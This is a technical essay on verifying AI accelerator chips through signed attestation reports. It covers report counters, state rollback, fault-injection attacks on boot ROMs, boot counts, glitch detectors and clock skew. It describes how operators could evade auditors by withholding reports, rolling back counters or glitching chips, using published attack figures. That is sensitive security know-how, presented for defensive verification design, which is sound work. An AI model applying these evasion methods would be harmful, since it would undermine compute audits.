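This works only if the chip retains the number. A device that resumes after a restart or a crash should have the same stored data as before. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) calls this property state continuity. An attacker breaks it with a state rollback, restoring an earlier copy of the data so that the device loses its record of what has happened since. Unlike a firmware rollback, which restores old code, a state rollback may leave the firmware unchanged.

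NVIDIA's published GPU claims include no count of signed reports. The Entity Attestation Token standard makes no field mandatory, and the Open Compute Project's profile doesn't require a count either, although a manufacturer could put one in a private field. These standards would allow a manufacturer to build the chip in the following examples.

### What the numbers show

Suppose the verifier asks for a report every day and has received numbers 1041 and 1042.

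**The verifier receives report 1045 right after report 1042.** The chip has signed two reports, 1043 and 1044, that never reached the verifier. The network may have dropped them, the server's software may have crashed before sending them, or a customer renting the GPU may have requested them. The suspicious explanation is that the operator checked the chip himself, saw a failure and withheld the reports. The verifier should ask for the missing reports and check their nonces to see whether they answered its own requests. An honest operator can usually supply them if his software saves every report the chip signs.

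**After three silent days, the next report is number 1043.** If nobody has restored the counter, the chip signed nothing during the silence, so it was off or received no requests. If the verifier's records show that it did send requests, something stopped them from reaching the chip. The chip may still have been working at full load, because it can compute without signing reports. A clock inside the chip could help to measure the gap. If someone has restored the counter, there may be hidden reports. For example, a chip that had signed everything up to 1050 and then gone back to its data from 1042 would also report 1043.

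**The next report is also numbered 1042.** If it contains the old nonce, it is a replay, and the ordinary nonce check will reject it. Software that sends a message twice has the same effect. A second 1042 with a new nonce and a valid signature is much more serious, because a working counter never gives two different reports the same number. Somebody may have restored an earlier copy of the chip's stored data, or two devices may be signing with the same key. A badly designed chip could also repeat a number without any tampering, if it sends a report before saving the new number and then loses power.

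### How a device can be made to forget

The best-known demonstration of state rollback used an iPhone 5c. The phone made its user wait after several wrong passcodes and could erase its data after ten. Its encryption depended on a key locked inside the main processor, so an attacker couldn't guess passcodes on another computer. But the phone kept its record of wrong guesses in a separate flash memory chip.

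In *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, Skorobogatov (2016) copied the phone's flash memory, entered six wrong passcodes and restored the earlier contents. The phone then allowed six more guesses without a long delay, although the director of the FBI had told reporters a few months earlier that the method "doesn't work." Skorobogatov estimated that trying every four-digit passcode would take about 40 hours, or 20 with several copies of the memory chip. The equipment cost less than $100.

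The attacker didn't need to decrypt or edit the stored data, because the earlier copy was genuine. Undocumented features of the memory chip delayed the copying but didn't prevent it. Repeatedly restoring the same chip wears it out. Trying every four-digit code takes at most 1,667 restorations, which the memory could probably withstand, but trying every six-digit code takes more than 160,000. The attacker can avoid this limit by using working copies of the chip.

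Skorobogatov suggests that the processor and memory should authenticate each other with a challenge and response, which would prevent replays as a nonce does. An AI chip that kept its report counter in ordinary flash on the circuit board would need similar protection, since a suspected operator possesses the board.

### Where to keep the counter

The alternatives differ in how often they can record a new number and in who could restore an old one. The table's figures for on-chip memory come from Parno and colleagues, who tested three Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), small security chips found in many computers. The figures for flash come from *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), which measured the counters of SGX, an Intel technology that isolates sensitive programs from the rest of a computer.

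| Location | Wear | Cost | Rollback risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses | One fuse per step | Space on the chip | Very low, because a burned fuse stays burned |
| On-chip memory that keeps its contents without power | About 100,000 writes | 34–82 ms per write | Low without a physical attack on the chip |
| Flash on the circuit board | About 1.05 million writes | 80–250 ms per increase | High unless the memory can prove that its contents are current |
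| Remote service | None on the chip | Network delay, and no counting when the service is unreachable | Depends on who controls the service |

Wear matters more when the chip reports more often. At one report a day, a chip with 128 fuses, as in Caliptra's main firmware floor, would run out in about four months, while the TPM memory would last more than 270 years. At one report a minute, the TPM memory would last 69 days and Intel's flash about two years. *Speicher* (2019), a design for secure storage, rejects the SGX counters because they are slow and wear out within days under heavy use.

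Intel's counters also had a rollback problem. Matetic and colleagues found that the counters were stored in flash memory shared with the computer's startup firmware, and that reinstalling Intel's software or removing a battery deleted them all. On a chip with this design, a counter could return to 1 after an ordinary repair.

### TrInc, Memoir and ROTE

Three research systems show what a trustworthy counter requires. All three protect general software, but their methods also apply to attested reports.

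*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) describes a device meant to stop a computer from sending different parties conflicting messages. The device has little more than a counter and a signing key. Each message it signs includes the counter's old and new values, and it never signs for the same step twice. If the last report received ended at 1042, a report marked "1044 to 1045" would show that two earlier reports are missing, while one marked "1042 to 1045" would show that the device had skipped 1043 and 1044 and that no report is missing. If the old and new values are equal, the message only states the current count. A verifier can request such a message with a nonce to learn the count without raising it.

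Levin and colleagues use this for audits. The auditor sends the last count it saw along with a nonce, and the computer must return its current count and every signed entry since then. A power cut could destroy an entry before the computer saves it, so the device itself keeps the most recent few, perhaps ten. An honest operator could then recover a recent report after a crash, so a dishonest one would find it harder to blame a crash for a missing report.

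To sign *n* messages without contradicting itself, the device needs at least log₂ *n* bits of memory. With fewer, it would have to return to an earlier state and could sign a second message there. A million reports need only 20 rewritable bits, but would use up a million fuses if the device counted with fuses instead. On a smartcard, signing a message and raising the counter took 230 milliseconds, which is slow for a busy network but fast enough for a daily report.

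TrInc assumes that its counter never decreases. Many devices can't keep all their data in protected memory, so they store it on an ordinary disk and use a protected counter to check that it is current. Parno and colleagues point out that if the computer crashes after raising the counter but before saving the new data, no copy on the disk will ever match the counter, and the device will not continue. In a fleet of AI chips, power cuts would then cause some chips to stop reporting permanently, which would look like sabotage.

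Their solution is to store a hash of the device's whole history:

new history = hash(old history, latest request)

The computer saves each request to disk before passing it to the device. After a crash, the computer supplies the last request and the data as it stood before that request, and the device checks that together they produce the protected hash. If they do, the device can safely repeat the request. The software must always give the same output for the same input, so that an attacker who forces a crash learns nothing new. A chip built this way might send report 1042 twice after a power cut, but both copies would have the same nonce.

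This protection added 76 milliseconds to each request, 33 of them for writing to the TPM's memory and most of the rest for writing to disk. The team also produced a machine-checked proof that the design preserves continuity. As a test, they built a version of TrInc on it and noted that an attacker who could roll back TrInc's state could sign several messages with the same counter value, as in the case of the second 1042.

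ROTE keeps the count on other machines. Whenever a protected program changes its data, it sends a new counter value to a group of helpers, and after a restart it asks them for the latest one. Matetic and colleagues give the number of helpers needed as

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

where *f* is the number that the attacker controls and *u* is the number that may be unreachable at one time. Up to *u* helpers may miss an update. When the program later asks for the value, another *u* may not answer and *f* may lie, which still leaves one honest helper with the latest number. Tolerating one compromised helper and two unreachable ones takes six. On a local network, an update took only 1–2 milliseconds, but it took hundreds of milliseconds when the helpers were far apart.

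The only way to roll ROTE back is to reset every participating machine to its initial state. This is a strong guarantee when the machines belong to different people, but in an AI data center they may all belong to the suspected operator, who can reset every one. To prevent this, some of the machines would have to be outside the operator's control, which would mean longer delays. A full reset would still be obvious to an auditor with old reports, because every count would start again at the same time.

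Later work has mostly tried to reduce the overhead of this protection or make it easier to use. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) offers it as a cloud service that handled several thousand requests a second with a 30-millisecond delay when it used Microsoft's Azure Table storage. *CRISP* (2024) works with several sources of counters and warns that relying on a remote party can be slow. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) copies a program's disk writes to backup machines, so that the program can recover its lost data as well as detect the loss. Its reported overhead is 19%.

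An auditor can detect some rollbacks from its own database of past reports. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) describes how to expose rollbacks using the records of a server's remote clients, so the server doesn't need a protected counter that survives restarts. Likewise, an auditor that has recorded a counter value of 1042 will notice if the chip returns to 1030. But if the chip moves past 1042 and none of the later reports arrive, the auditor can't detect a return to 1042.

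### When reports stop

Report numbers help only after another report arrives. Until then, the verifier has to decide how to interpret the lack of one. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for this. It is a public draft from two companies and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government.

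In the draft, software inside a protected machine repeatedly checks the machine's state. By default, it checks the running software every 60 seconds. A component called the publisher sends the signed results to an outside verifier. Each result has a number, and the verifier rejects any result whose number isn't higher than the last one it saw. It would reject a repeated 1042 but accept 1045 straight after 1042, so an auditor would need an extra rule to detect skipped numbers. The numbers also count only the publisher's messages, and a GPU inside the machine could sign reports that are never included in those messages.

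The recommended maximum gap between reports is twice the reporting interval. If the machine stops supplying evidence for that long, the publisher announces a failure. If the publisher itself stops publishing, the verifier marks the machine as untrusted. A machine that reports every minute would lose its trusted status after two minutes without a report. The same rule applied to Fleet Intelligence's daily check would allow a gap of two days, long enough to take a chip out of its server and put it back.

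Treating a machine as untrusted when its reports stop suits a company that rents a server, because the company can withhold its encryption keys until the machine reports again. An operator who owns the chips may not need anything from the auditor to keep using them, so missing reports have consequences for him only if a license, contract or treaty imposes them. Like NVIDIA's threat model, the draft excludes denial of service. It leaves protection against physical attacks to the cloud provider's security staff, but in an export-control audit those staff work for the suspect.

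### Could a reboot hide a withheld report?

Under the draft, every reboot starts a new session and resets the counter. The verifier must stop trusting the old session and check the machine again from the beginning. This is a sensible way to decide whether to trust the machine now, but it erases evidence of what happened before the reboot.

Suppose the verifier has received result 1042. The machine then produces 1043, which records a failure. The operator blocks it, restores the genuine firmware and reboots. The new session starts with a low number and passes every check. An honest operator who rebooted after 1042 would produce the same messages, so the verifier cannot tell that a report was withheld. The draft also calls for a public log of results, which would expose a publisher that sent the verifier a result different from the one it logged, but an operator who controls the network could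 block both the verifier's copy and the log's.

The operator has to finish before the limit on silence expires. With results every minute, he has only two minutes, which may well be too short to restart a large AI server. With daily results, he has plenty of time.

If the count survived reboots, the first result of the new session would be numbered 1044, and the verifier could demand result 1043. A boot count would show only that the machine had restarted. A count that survives reboots has to be stored in non-volatile memory, and saving it every minute would wear out memory like the TPM's in the 69 days calculated above.

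One version of Memoir, a system by Parno and colleagues, limits this wear by keeping its running history in fast memory and writing to lasting memory only twice per boot. A backup power supply gives it time to save the history before an outage. Memoir also sets a marker in lasting memory while the history is unsaved. If somebody cuts the power before the history is saved, the marker remains and the device rejects its history. An AI chip could instead report that its count was incomplete. Real power failures would trigger the same report, but the operator could no longer pass the event off as an orderly reboot. The team also suggested adding a capacitor to the TPM with just enough energy to save a few bytes when the power fails, which would be a small addition to an AI server.

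### Outages and maintenance

Most missing reports will have ordinary explanations, such as a failed network switch, a software update or an outage at the verifier's own data center. How many false alarms they cause depends heavily on the verifier's limit on missing reports. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 chips, each report has a 1% chance of going missing, independently of the others, and the verifier raises an alarm after two misses in a row from the same chip. The verifier would get about 10 false alarms a day if chips reported daily, and about 14,000 a day if they reported every minute.

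If reports come every minute, the verifier could wait for five misses in a row before raising an alarm. It would then expect one false alarm in about 70 days, and an attacker would still have only a few minutes before detection. A limit of twice the interval is therefore a poor choice for a large fleet with frequent reports. This estimate assumes that reports are lost independently. A broken switch may block reports from hundreds of chips for an hour, and tolerating a few more missed reports won't prevent those false alarms.

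The verifier can check whether an outage explains missing reports by looking at reports from other machines. If a switch failed, other machines connected to it should have stopped reporting at the same time. If the verifier's server failed, unrelated operators should have gaps too. Operators can announce maintenance in advance, as they would a firmware rollback, and the verifier can watch for chips that need maintenance unusually often.

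A genuine outage can still hide tampering with one chip among the hundreds affected. Spina and colleagues recommend that verifiers be able to request an immediate, unscheduled check, and the end of an outage is a good time for one. The check would catch altered firmware that was still running, but not a chip whose key somebody had copied during the outage. An inspector would have to examine some of the chips to look for signs of that.

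### How an attacker could keep the record clean

An operator who knows that his chip would fail a check can block the verifier's request and restore the genuine firmware before the time limit expires. The next report will then have the next number, so the counter shows no gap. The counter mainly catches an operator who lets the chip sign a report and then withholds it because he dislikes the result. This is still useful, because an attacker who wants to know whether his changes show up in a report has to request one, and each test on that chip raises the count. He can avoid this by testing on another chip.

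If the chip keeps its count in unprotected flash, an attacker with access to the circuit board may be able to change the number without controlling the root of trust. Someone with an extracted signing key can put any number in a forged report, but this doesn't advance the real chip's counter. If he forges report 1043 and the real chip later signs its own report 1043 for the same verifier, the duplicate reveals that the key was copied. He can avoid this by stopping the real chip from sending reports, or by having it sign one report for each forgery and discarding the chip's version.

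A period with no reports is the easiest anomaly for an operator to excuse, since every data center has outages. Skipped report numbers are harder to excuse if the chip keeps copies of its recent reports, because the auditor can ask for the missing ones. If other customers also use the chip, the auditor will need their records too, or reports they legitimately requested will look like gaps. Two different reports with the same number are almost impossible to excuse, provided the manufacturer has confirmed by testing that a power cut can't cause them.

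## Resets, crashes and power dips left by fault injection

An attacker who can't find a software flaw in the root of trust may try fault injection, hoping a brief disturbance will make the processor skip a security check or corrupt a value at the right moment. Most attempts fail, and on the chips below a failure usually meant another restart, so an attack can involve hundreds or thousands of restarts. Whether a verifier learns of them depends on what the chip counts and how early in startup it begins counting.

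### Why most attempts fail

A processor works correctly only within certain ranges of voltage, clock speed and temperature. A short drop in voltage can make it skip an instruction or store a wrong value. An attacker wants to cause such an error in one particular instruction, such as the one that stops the chip after a failed signature check. He usually can't see which instruction is running, so he has to guess when to disturb the processor. He also has to guess how strongly, because a weak disturbance changes nothing and a strong one crashes the processor. Useful errors occur in a narrow range of strengths between these, and even there they are unpredictable.

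An attempt that has no effect can also require a restart. An attacker targeting startup has often replaced the manufacturer's firmware with his own. If the disturbance does nothing, the chip rejects this firmware and stops, and he has to reset it before trying again.

Fault injection doesn't always require physical access. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that some processors' power-management software lets an attacker cause voltage faults remotely. *SoK* also explains why attackers care more about how long a method takes to succeed than about its success rate. A method that works 1% of the time and allows ten attempts a minute takes ten minutes on average, while one that works 0.1% of the time and allows 1,000 attempts a minute takes one minute. For a verifier, the number of attempts matters more. The faster method needs about 1,000 attempts and the slower one about 100, so the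 method an attacker would prefer could leave ten times as many restarts to find.

### How many attempts the published attacks took

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren and Krachenfels attacked the AMD Secure Processor in the Naples, Rome and Milan generations of server processors. They disturbed its voltage while the boot ROM was checking the public key used to verify firmware. When the fault worked, the chip accepted their own key and ran firmware they had signed. This gave them the root seed from which Milan derives its signing keys, five years before Shen and Qin got it with software alone.

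Each attempt took about three seconds, so the researchers could make just over 1,100 an hour. Every failure ended in a reset. On each processor, the first success came in less than six hours, or at most about 6,900 attempts. When the researchers concentrated on the settings that had worked, the success rate rose to between 0.13% and 0.20%. In all the experiments on the Milan processor, they made 486,695 attempts, equal to about 18 days of continuous resetting, and succeeded 170 times.

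The paper gives average waits of 13.5 minutes for Naples and 46.5 minutes for Milan once the settings were known. The attempt counts imply about 27 minutes for Naples, twice the stated figure. The successes were unevenly spread over time, which may explain the difference, but relying on the counts is safer.

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip for cars and other embedded devices that includes a small GPU. Its boot ROM contains a hidden loader for NVIDIA's own testing. Fuses disable this loader in finished products, but a fault during the fuse check gave the team access to it. The first two successes came about eight hours into the search for a working glitch. After the team narrowed the search, access took under ten seconds, and usually under two. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts.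 The attack didn't change the fuses, so a lifecycle state read from them would still have been that of a production chip.

In 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack on the boot ROM of the original Xbox One, which had withstood attackers for about 12 years. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that his search took roughly 100,000 to millions of reboots. The attack needs two faults during the same startup. Each works about 1% of the time, so both work about once in 10,000 attempts.

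| Chip | Developing the attack | Repeating it with known settings |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Naples | First success within 6 hours | 1 success in about 510 attempts |
| AMD Rome | First success within 6 hours | 1 in about 580 |
| AMD Milan | First success within 6 hours | 1 in about 780 |
| NVIDIA Tegra X2 | First success after about 8 hours | Under 10 seconds; attempts not published |
| Xbox One | About 100,000 to millions of reboots | 1 in about 10,000 |

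None of these is a data-center GPU. NVIDIA told Bittner and colleagues that all its newer Tegra chips have countermeasures, and its current GPUs may well have them too. If so, attacking one of those GPUs would probably take more attempts than attacking the Tegra X2 did.

The traces also depend on what the attacker wants. To run altered firmware on a server, he has to repeat the fault every time it starts. Buhren and Krachenfels point out that a small controller hidden in the server's case could do this automatically. A customer's attested reports would still pass, but on the Milan figures each startup would take about 40 minutes longer on average. To get the signing key, he needs to succeed only once, and the server can start normally from then on.

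### Fields that could record a restart

The Open Compute Project's profile has three optional fields about restarts, which differ in how much they reveal. Suppose a verifier receives reports on Monday and Tuesday, and between them the chip restarted either once for maintenance or 780 times under attack.

| Field | After 1 restart | After 780 restarts | Needs lasting storage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | Less than the time since Monday's report | The same | No |
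| Boot seed | Differs from Monday's | The same | No |
| Boot count | Up by 1 | Up by 780, if the chip counts them all | Yes |

Only the boot count distinguishes the attack from the maintenance. Lundblade and colleagues note that the count requires persistent storage, so an attacker may be able to restore an old value, as with a counter that numbers reports. Some flash memory has a protected area meant to prevent this, but *Keyless Entry* (2025) describes using fault injection to break that protection too.

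The standard also lets a device report uptime and boot count separately for each of its parts. A GPU could therefore report one boot count for its security processor and another for the whole card, which would help reveal an attack that restarted only one of them.

Many servers already have another source of signed counts, a Trusted Platform Module, which can sign a statement called a quote that includes a reset count and a restart count. The reset count goes up when the module starts afresh, normally because the server has powered up or rebooted. The restart count goes up when the server resumes from a state such as hibernation, and returns to zero at the next reset. The module is usually on the server's motherboard, so it counts the server's resets and restarts rather than the GPU's. If someone removes the GPU and attacks it on a bench, the module records nothing except perhaps the server's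 own shutdown. The owner can also clear the module, which sets both counts to zero, although a verifier with older quotes would notice the drop.

NVIDIA's GPU claims include none of these fields or counts, and it is unclear whether any AI chip now on sale reports them. For most GPUs, a verifier would have to learn about restarts from the server's logs, which a dishonest operator can edit.

### Faults that come before the count

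Adding a boot count to the report wouldn't necessarily help, because the attacks on AMD's processors, the Tegra X2 and the Xbox One all targeted the boot ROM, the first code to run. The fault on the Tegra X2 came within a few thousandths of a second of the reset.

If ordinary firmware updates the boot count, the count can change only after the boot ROM has checked and started that firmware, so failed attempts would leave it unchanged. On the Milan figures, about 779 attempts would fail before one succeeded and ran the attacker's firmware, which needn't update the count either. Once the attacker restored the genuine firmware, the count would rise by one, just as it does after maintenance. The Trusted Platform Module's reset count also leaves out failed attempts, because it rises only when the server's firmware sends the module a startup command.

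The boot ROM could instead update the count as its first step and wait for the write to finish before doing anything else. This would add less than a tenth of a second to each startup with memory like that in the TPMs that Parno and colleagues tested. Such memory lasts for about 100,000 writes, far more than a sound chip that restarted once a day would ever use. An attack at 1,100 resets an hour would use them up in just under four days, and the chip could then refuse to start.

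The attacker could also try to make the chip skip the counting step, but this extra fault would have to work nearly every time, because the count goes up whenever it fails. If it worked 1% of the time, like each of the faults on the Xbox One, the count would still include 99% of his attempts. The counter therefore remains useful even if the attacker often defeats it, unlike other security checks, which have to hold on every attempt.

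### Detecting the power dip

Host telemetry is very unlikely to show the disturbance itself, because the voltage drops last only millionths of a second and the driver that reads the GPU's sensors isn't running that early in startup. Detecting the drops requires a circuit on the chip. A brownout detector resets the chip when the supply voltage is too low for reliable operation, and a glitch detector is designed to catch much shorter disturbances.

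NVIDIA has patented a glitch detector in which circuits on separate power supplies within a chip monitor one another and raise an alert. Bittner and colleagues consider the idea promising but warn that some voltage drops may cause a fault without setting off the detector.

The RP2350, an inexpensive microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, has had the most public testing. It contains four glitch detectors, according to IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures*. Raspberry Pi invited hackers to extract a secret from the chip, and they found five different attacks (Chaos Computer Club's *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches* covers the challenge and the fixes that followed). Each detector measures at a particular spot, so an electromagnetic pulse aimed at another part of the chip may go unnoticed (Muench, 2025).

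Raspberry Pi fixed several of the weaknesses in later revisions. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) then attacked one of the newer chips with a laser while its glitch detectors were at maximum sensitivity. The laser restored full debug access to one of the chip's two cores until a full reset. The permanent setting that disables debugging never changed, so a report that only copied this setting would have been misleading.

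A glitch detector that raises no alarm doesn't prove that nobody has attacked the chip. But by blocking cheaper methods, it may push attackers toward ones that leave physical damage for an inspector to find. Plin's attack, for example, used about $250,000 of equipment and required destructive preparation to expose the back of the chip.

A detector that only resets the chip gives a remote verifier very little information. The chip also has to store a record of the alarm and include it in later signed reports, and NVIDIA's GPU claims have no field for this. False alarms are likely too. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, tens of thousands of GPUs can change their power draw at the same moment, shifting a data center's demand by tens of megawatts. These shifts might set off the detector on a sound chip if its power supply is weak.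 Recording how long after startup each alarm occurred would help distinguish these false alarms from attacks. Alarms caused by load changes should occur while the chip is working, whereas attacks on the boot ROM occur immediately after a reset, before any work starts.

### How often sound GPUs restart

Meta's record from training Llama 3 is the usual reference for failures in a large GPU cluster. Training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, with 47 planned interruptions and 419 unexpected ones. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives the cluster's size as up to 16,384 GPUs, or one unexpected interruption per GPU every 5.8 years.

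An interruption means that the training job stopped, not necessarily that a GPU reset. Software bugs caused 54 of the 419 interruptions, and network switches or cables caused 35. *Leto* (2026) cites one study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance, where restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and another of 256 GPUs, where it resolved 73%. These figures differ too much for either to be a good guide to a different data center.

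*Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a field study of NVIDIA's A100 and H100, lists two errors that require operators to reset the GPU or reboot the server. In one, the GPU loses its connection to the server. In the other, the processor that manages the GPU's resources stops responding. Faults in the high-speed links between GPUs can also require a reset.

Meta's newer paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, at eight GPUs per server. Only 38 of the 678 interruptions in the newer job, or 5.6%, were system reboots. Kernel faults caused another 39 interruptions, and Meta rebooted servers after those too, so the system reboot figure understates the number of restarts. At 100,000 GPUs, the paper reports a failure every 18 minutes,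 or one per GPU every 3.4 years.

Planned restarts are probably more common. Maintenance such as firmware upgrades interrupted the Llama 3 job about once a day, though an operator can announce this work in advance. Even a GPU that restarted every week would take 15 years to reach 780 restarts, while an attack at the speed achieved on AMD's processors would take about 41 minutes.

If a chip counted every startup as soon as the first instruction ran, several hundred startups in an hour would be strong evidence of tampering. The main innocent explanation would be a faulty machine that keeps restarting. Failures cluster on a few machines. Meta, for example, traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers. A server stuck in a restart loop over a weekend could add hundreds of startups to its GPUs' counts.

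An operator might blame server crashes for a chip's many resets. The chip could make this excuse easier to check by counting completed and uncompleted startups separately. When a server crashes after loading its operating system, its GPUs have already finished starting, whereas a failed attack on the boot ROM leaves the startup incomplete. A defective chip might also fail in the boot ROM hundreds of times, but an operator who blames a defect should be able to hand over a chip that still has the defect.

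### A chip attacked in storage

An operator can avoid having to explain restarts by attacking a chip when nobody expects it to report, for example after listing it as a spare or as waiting for repair. If checks are a day apart, the operator may not need that excuse. Buhren and Krachenfels prepared their Milan system in under four hours, and with known settings the attack took less than an hour on average.

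If the boot ROM counts every startup, the count can expose an attack made while the chip was supposedly in storage. For example, a chip that reports a boot count of 212 just before storage should report around 213 when it returns to service, so a count of 992 would contradict the operator's story. The verifier should therefore ask for a report just before a chip leaves service and another as soon as it returns. For a new chip, the manufacturer would have to record the count before shipping, or the buyer could attack the chip before its first report without being detected. Repair technicians may restart a chip many times, so the repair center would need to record the count when the chip arrives and when it leaves.

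If the firmware keeps the count, the attacked chip may also come back with a count of 213. An inspector would then have to look for physical marks such as solder or missing components. Bittner and colleagues, for example, removed components from the circuit board and attached a wire to it.

An attacker who only needs a signing key can take it from a chip that no verifier has ever seen. Buhren and Krachenfels warn that an attacker could buy an AMD processor just to extract its key, since cloud customers accept a key from any genuine AMD processor. An auditor with a list of declared chips can reject keys from any other chip. The attacker then has to steal keys from declared chips, and the auditor can already have a record of those chips' earlier boot counts.

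### When the method carries over to other chips

All 486,695 attempts on Milan targeted a single processor. Cankaya expects attackers to practice on a spare chip, which they could throw away afterward. It is still unclear how many attempts the next chip would take.

*GlitchLab* (2026), a system that automates the search for voltage faults, found a fault of the desired kind in every campaign across three units of the same model. This suggests that an attacker who has broken one unit can expect to break others, though it doesn't show that the same settings would work. The AMD experiments used one processor from each generation, and Plin tested a single RP2350, so neither shows whether an attack carries over between units of the same model.

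Even if the settings carried over perfectly, a Milan processor would still take about 780 attempts on average. Some chips would give way much sooner. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1/780, the chance of success within ten attempts is about 1.3%. An operator with 100,000 such chips could try each one up to ten times and compromise about 1,300, adding no more than ten restarts to any chip. But the operator would have to attach equipment to all 100,000 chips and restart them nearly a million times in total. An unexplained rise in boot counts across the fleet would be easier to notice than a few suspicious chips.

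An attack as reliable as the one on the Tegra X2 would be much harder to spot. That attack takes a few seconds, and the operator could attribute the restarts to an engineer refitting a card. Boot counts are weak evidence of such attacks, so the verifier would have to rely on glitch detectors or physical inspection.

After any successful attack on the root of trust, the attacker can sign reports that give a false boot count, such as 213, and list no glitch alarms. But he can't lower the count stored on the chip if the hardware only lets it rise. If the stored count had reached 992, an inspector who restarted the chip with genuine firmware would find a count of at least 992, not the 213 in the last report.

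## Clock drift and elapsed time

A boot count shows how often a chip has started, but not how long it was off. A chip that spends an afternoon on an attacker's bench without starting adds no more to the count than one that reboots in two minutes. A clock could help show how long the chip was off. It could also reveal that somebody has moved the chip to another circuit board, because every clock runs slightly fast or slow by an amount that varies between clocks.

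A clock's offset is the difference between the time it shows and the true time. Its skew is the rate at which it gains or loses time against a reference, measured in parts per million (ppm), and its drift is the offset that builds up as a result. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a skew of 1 ppm produces a drift of 0.0864 seconds a day. Most computers keep time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal. A crystal that is off by 20 ppm may gain or lose about 1.7 seconds a day.

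To measure the skew, a verifier takes two readings and compares the time that passed on the chip's clock with the time that passed on its own:

skew = (chip's elapsed time − verifier's elapsed time) / verifier's elapsed time

If the verifier's clock advances by exactly a day and the chip's by a day and 1.04 seconds, the skew is about 12 ppm. Network delay makes the readings uncertain, but an uncertainty of 1 millisecond at one end of a day's observation adds an error of only 0.001/86,400, or about 0.012 ppm, so even an ordinary internet connection allows a precise estimate.

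### Dates and elapsed time

A chip can measure elapsed time by itself as long as it has power and a working crystal, but it can't work out the date. Unless a battery keeps a clock running, a chip that has just started can't determine whether it was off for a minute or a year. The date has to come from outside the chip, in a signed message. The operator's server, which passes the message on, can't alter it but can hold it back, leaving the chip with a date that is too early. An operator might do this to keep using an expired license.

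A verifier rarely needs the chip to report the date, because it knows when it sent the nonce and when the report came back. A count of elapsed time is more useful. If the count rises by only 20 hours between two reports a day apart, and the chip hasn't restarted, the chip's clock stopped for a while or ran slow, or the reported count is false.

Besides uptime, the Entity Attestation Token standard has an optional field for the date of the report. Lundblade and colleagues also let a device whose clock has not been set give the age of an earlier location reading in seconds instead of its date.

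There is little sign that AI chips use any of these fields. NVIDIA's list of GPU claims has no time value, although a GPU might sign one that the verifier leaves out of that list. The Open Compute Project's profile has no standard field for the date. It is unclear whether any other company's accelerators sign a time value. Most of the clock signals below are therefore possibilities for future chips.

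Uptime in whole seconds would be too coarse for measuring skew over short periods. *An Improved Clock-skew Measurement Technique for Revealing Hidden Services*, by Zander and Murdoch, names timestamp rounding and variations in network delay as the two main sources of noise. Rounding could make an estimate from two readings a day apart wrong by up to 12 ppm. Over 30 days without a restart, the maximum error would shrink to about 0.4 ppm. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by reporting milliseconds in one of the profile's private fields.

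### Telling identical computers apart

*Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting* (Kohno, Broido and Claffy, 2005) showed that clock skew can help distinguish computers over the internet. Many computers add timestamps to their network messages to improve performance, so the team could measure their clocks without modifying the computers. They plotted each clock's offset from their own over time and took the slope as its skew. Network delay can make a timestamp look late but never early, so they drew the line along the upper edge of the points, where the delays were shortest.

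The main test covered 69 PCs of the same model in a university computer lab for 38 days. Their skews ranged from about −6 to 49 ppm. The PCs' clocks ticked only ten times a second, but dozens of readings an hour let the team measure differences much smaller than a tick. A single PC's skew estimates for different 24-hour periods varied by 0.71 ppm on average, and by 5.32 ppm on the least stable machine. Maintenance by the lab's administrators apparently caused part of this variation by slightly changing the skew of several PCs. The team also measured a laptop's skew in homes, on a campus and in a public library, and the results were within 0.67 ppm of one another.

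Some of the 69 PCs had skews too similar to distinguish. In a fleet of 100,000 AI chips with skews spread evenly over the same 55 ppm, each 1 ppm band would contain about 1,800 chips. Skew therefore can't identify a chip, but the signing key already does that. Skew is more useful for detecting a change, because a randomly chosen replacement crystal would have only about a 1 in 55 chance of falling into the same 1 ppm band as the original.

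Later work suggests this is optimistic. *A Survey on Device Behavior Fingerprinting* (2020) describes studies that found skew isn't completely stable and most values are close to 0 ppm, so a replacement would match the original more often. *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification* concludes that the distribution of skews in a real network makes precise identification hard or even impossible.

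### How heat changes the skew

Kohno and colleagues noticed little difference in clock skew when they moved a laptop from a cooled machine room to a hot one, but they didn't test temperature rigorously. In *Hot or Not* (2006), Murdoch studied temperature as a way to find servers hidden behind Tor, an anonymity network. Traffic to a website makes its server work harder and heat up, which changes its crystal's rate. Somebody could send bursts of traffic to a hidden site, request timestamps from a list of suspected servers, and look for the one whose skew followed the bursts.

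In one of Murdoch's recordings, the temperature changed by only about half a degree Celsius over more than a day, and the skew varied by about 0.15 ppm. That variation is more than ten times the 0.012 ppm error calculated above, so a verifier that measures skew to within 0.012 ppm will mostly detect changes in temperature.

An AI server heats up by much more than half a degree when it goes from idle to full load, so its clock skew should change with its workload. This makes a replaced crystal harder to detect, but it also means a precise signed clock reading would contain some information about the chip's temperature. At present, the verifier gets temperature readings only through the operator's software.

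### What tampering does to the clock

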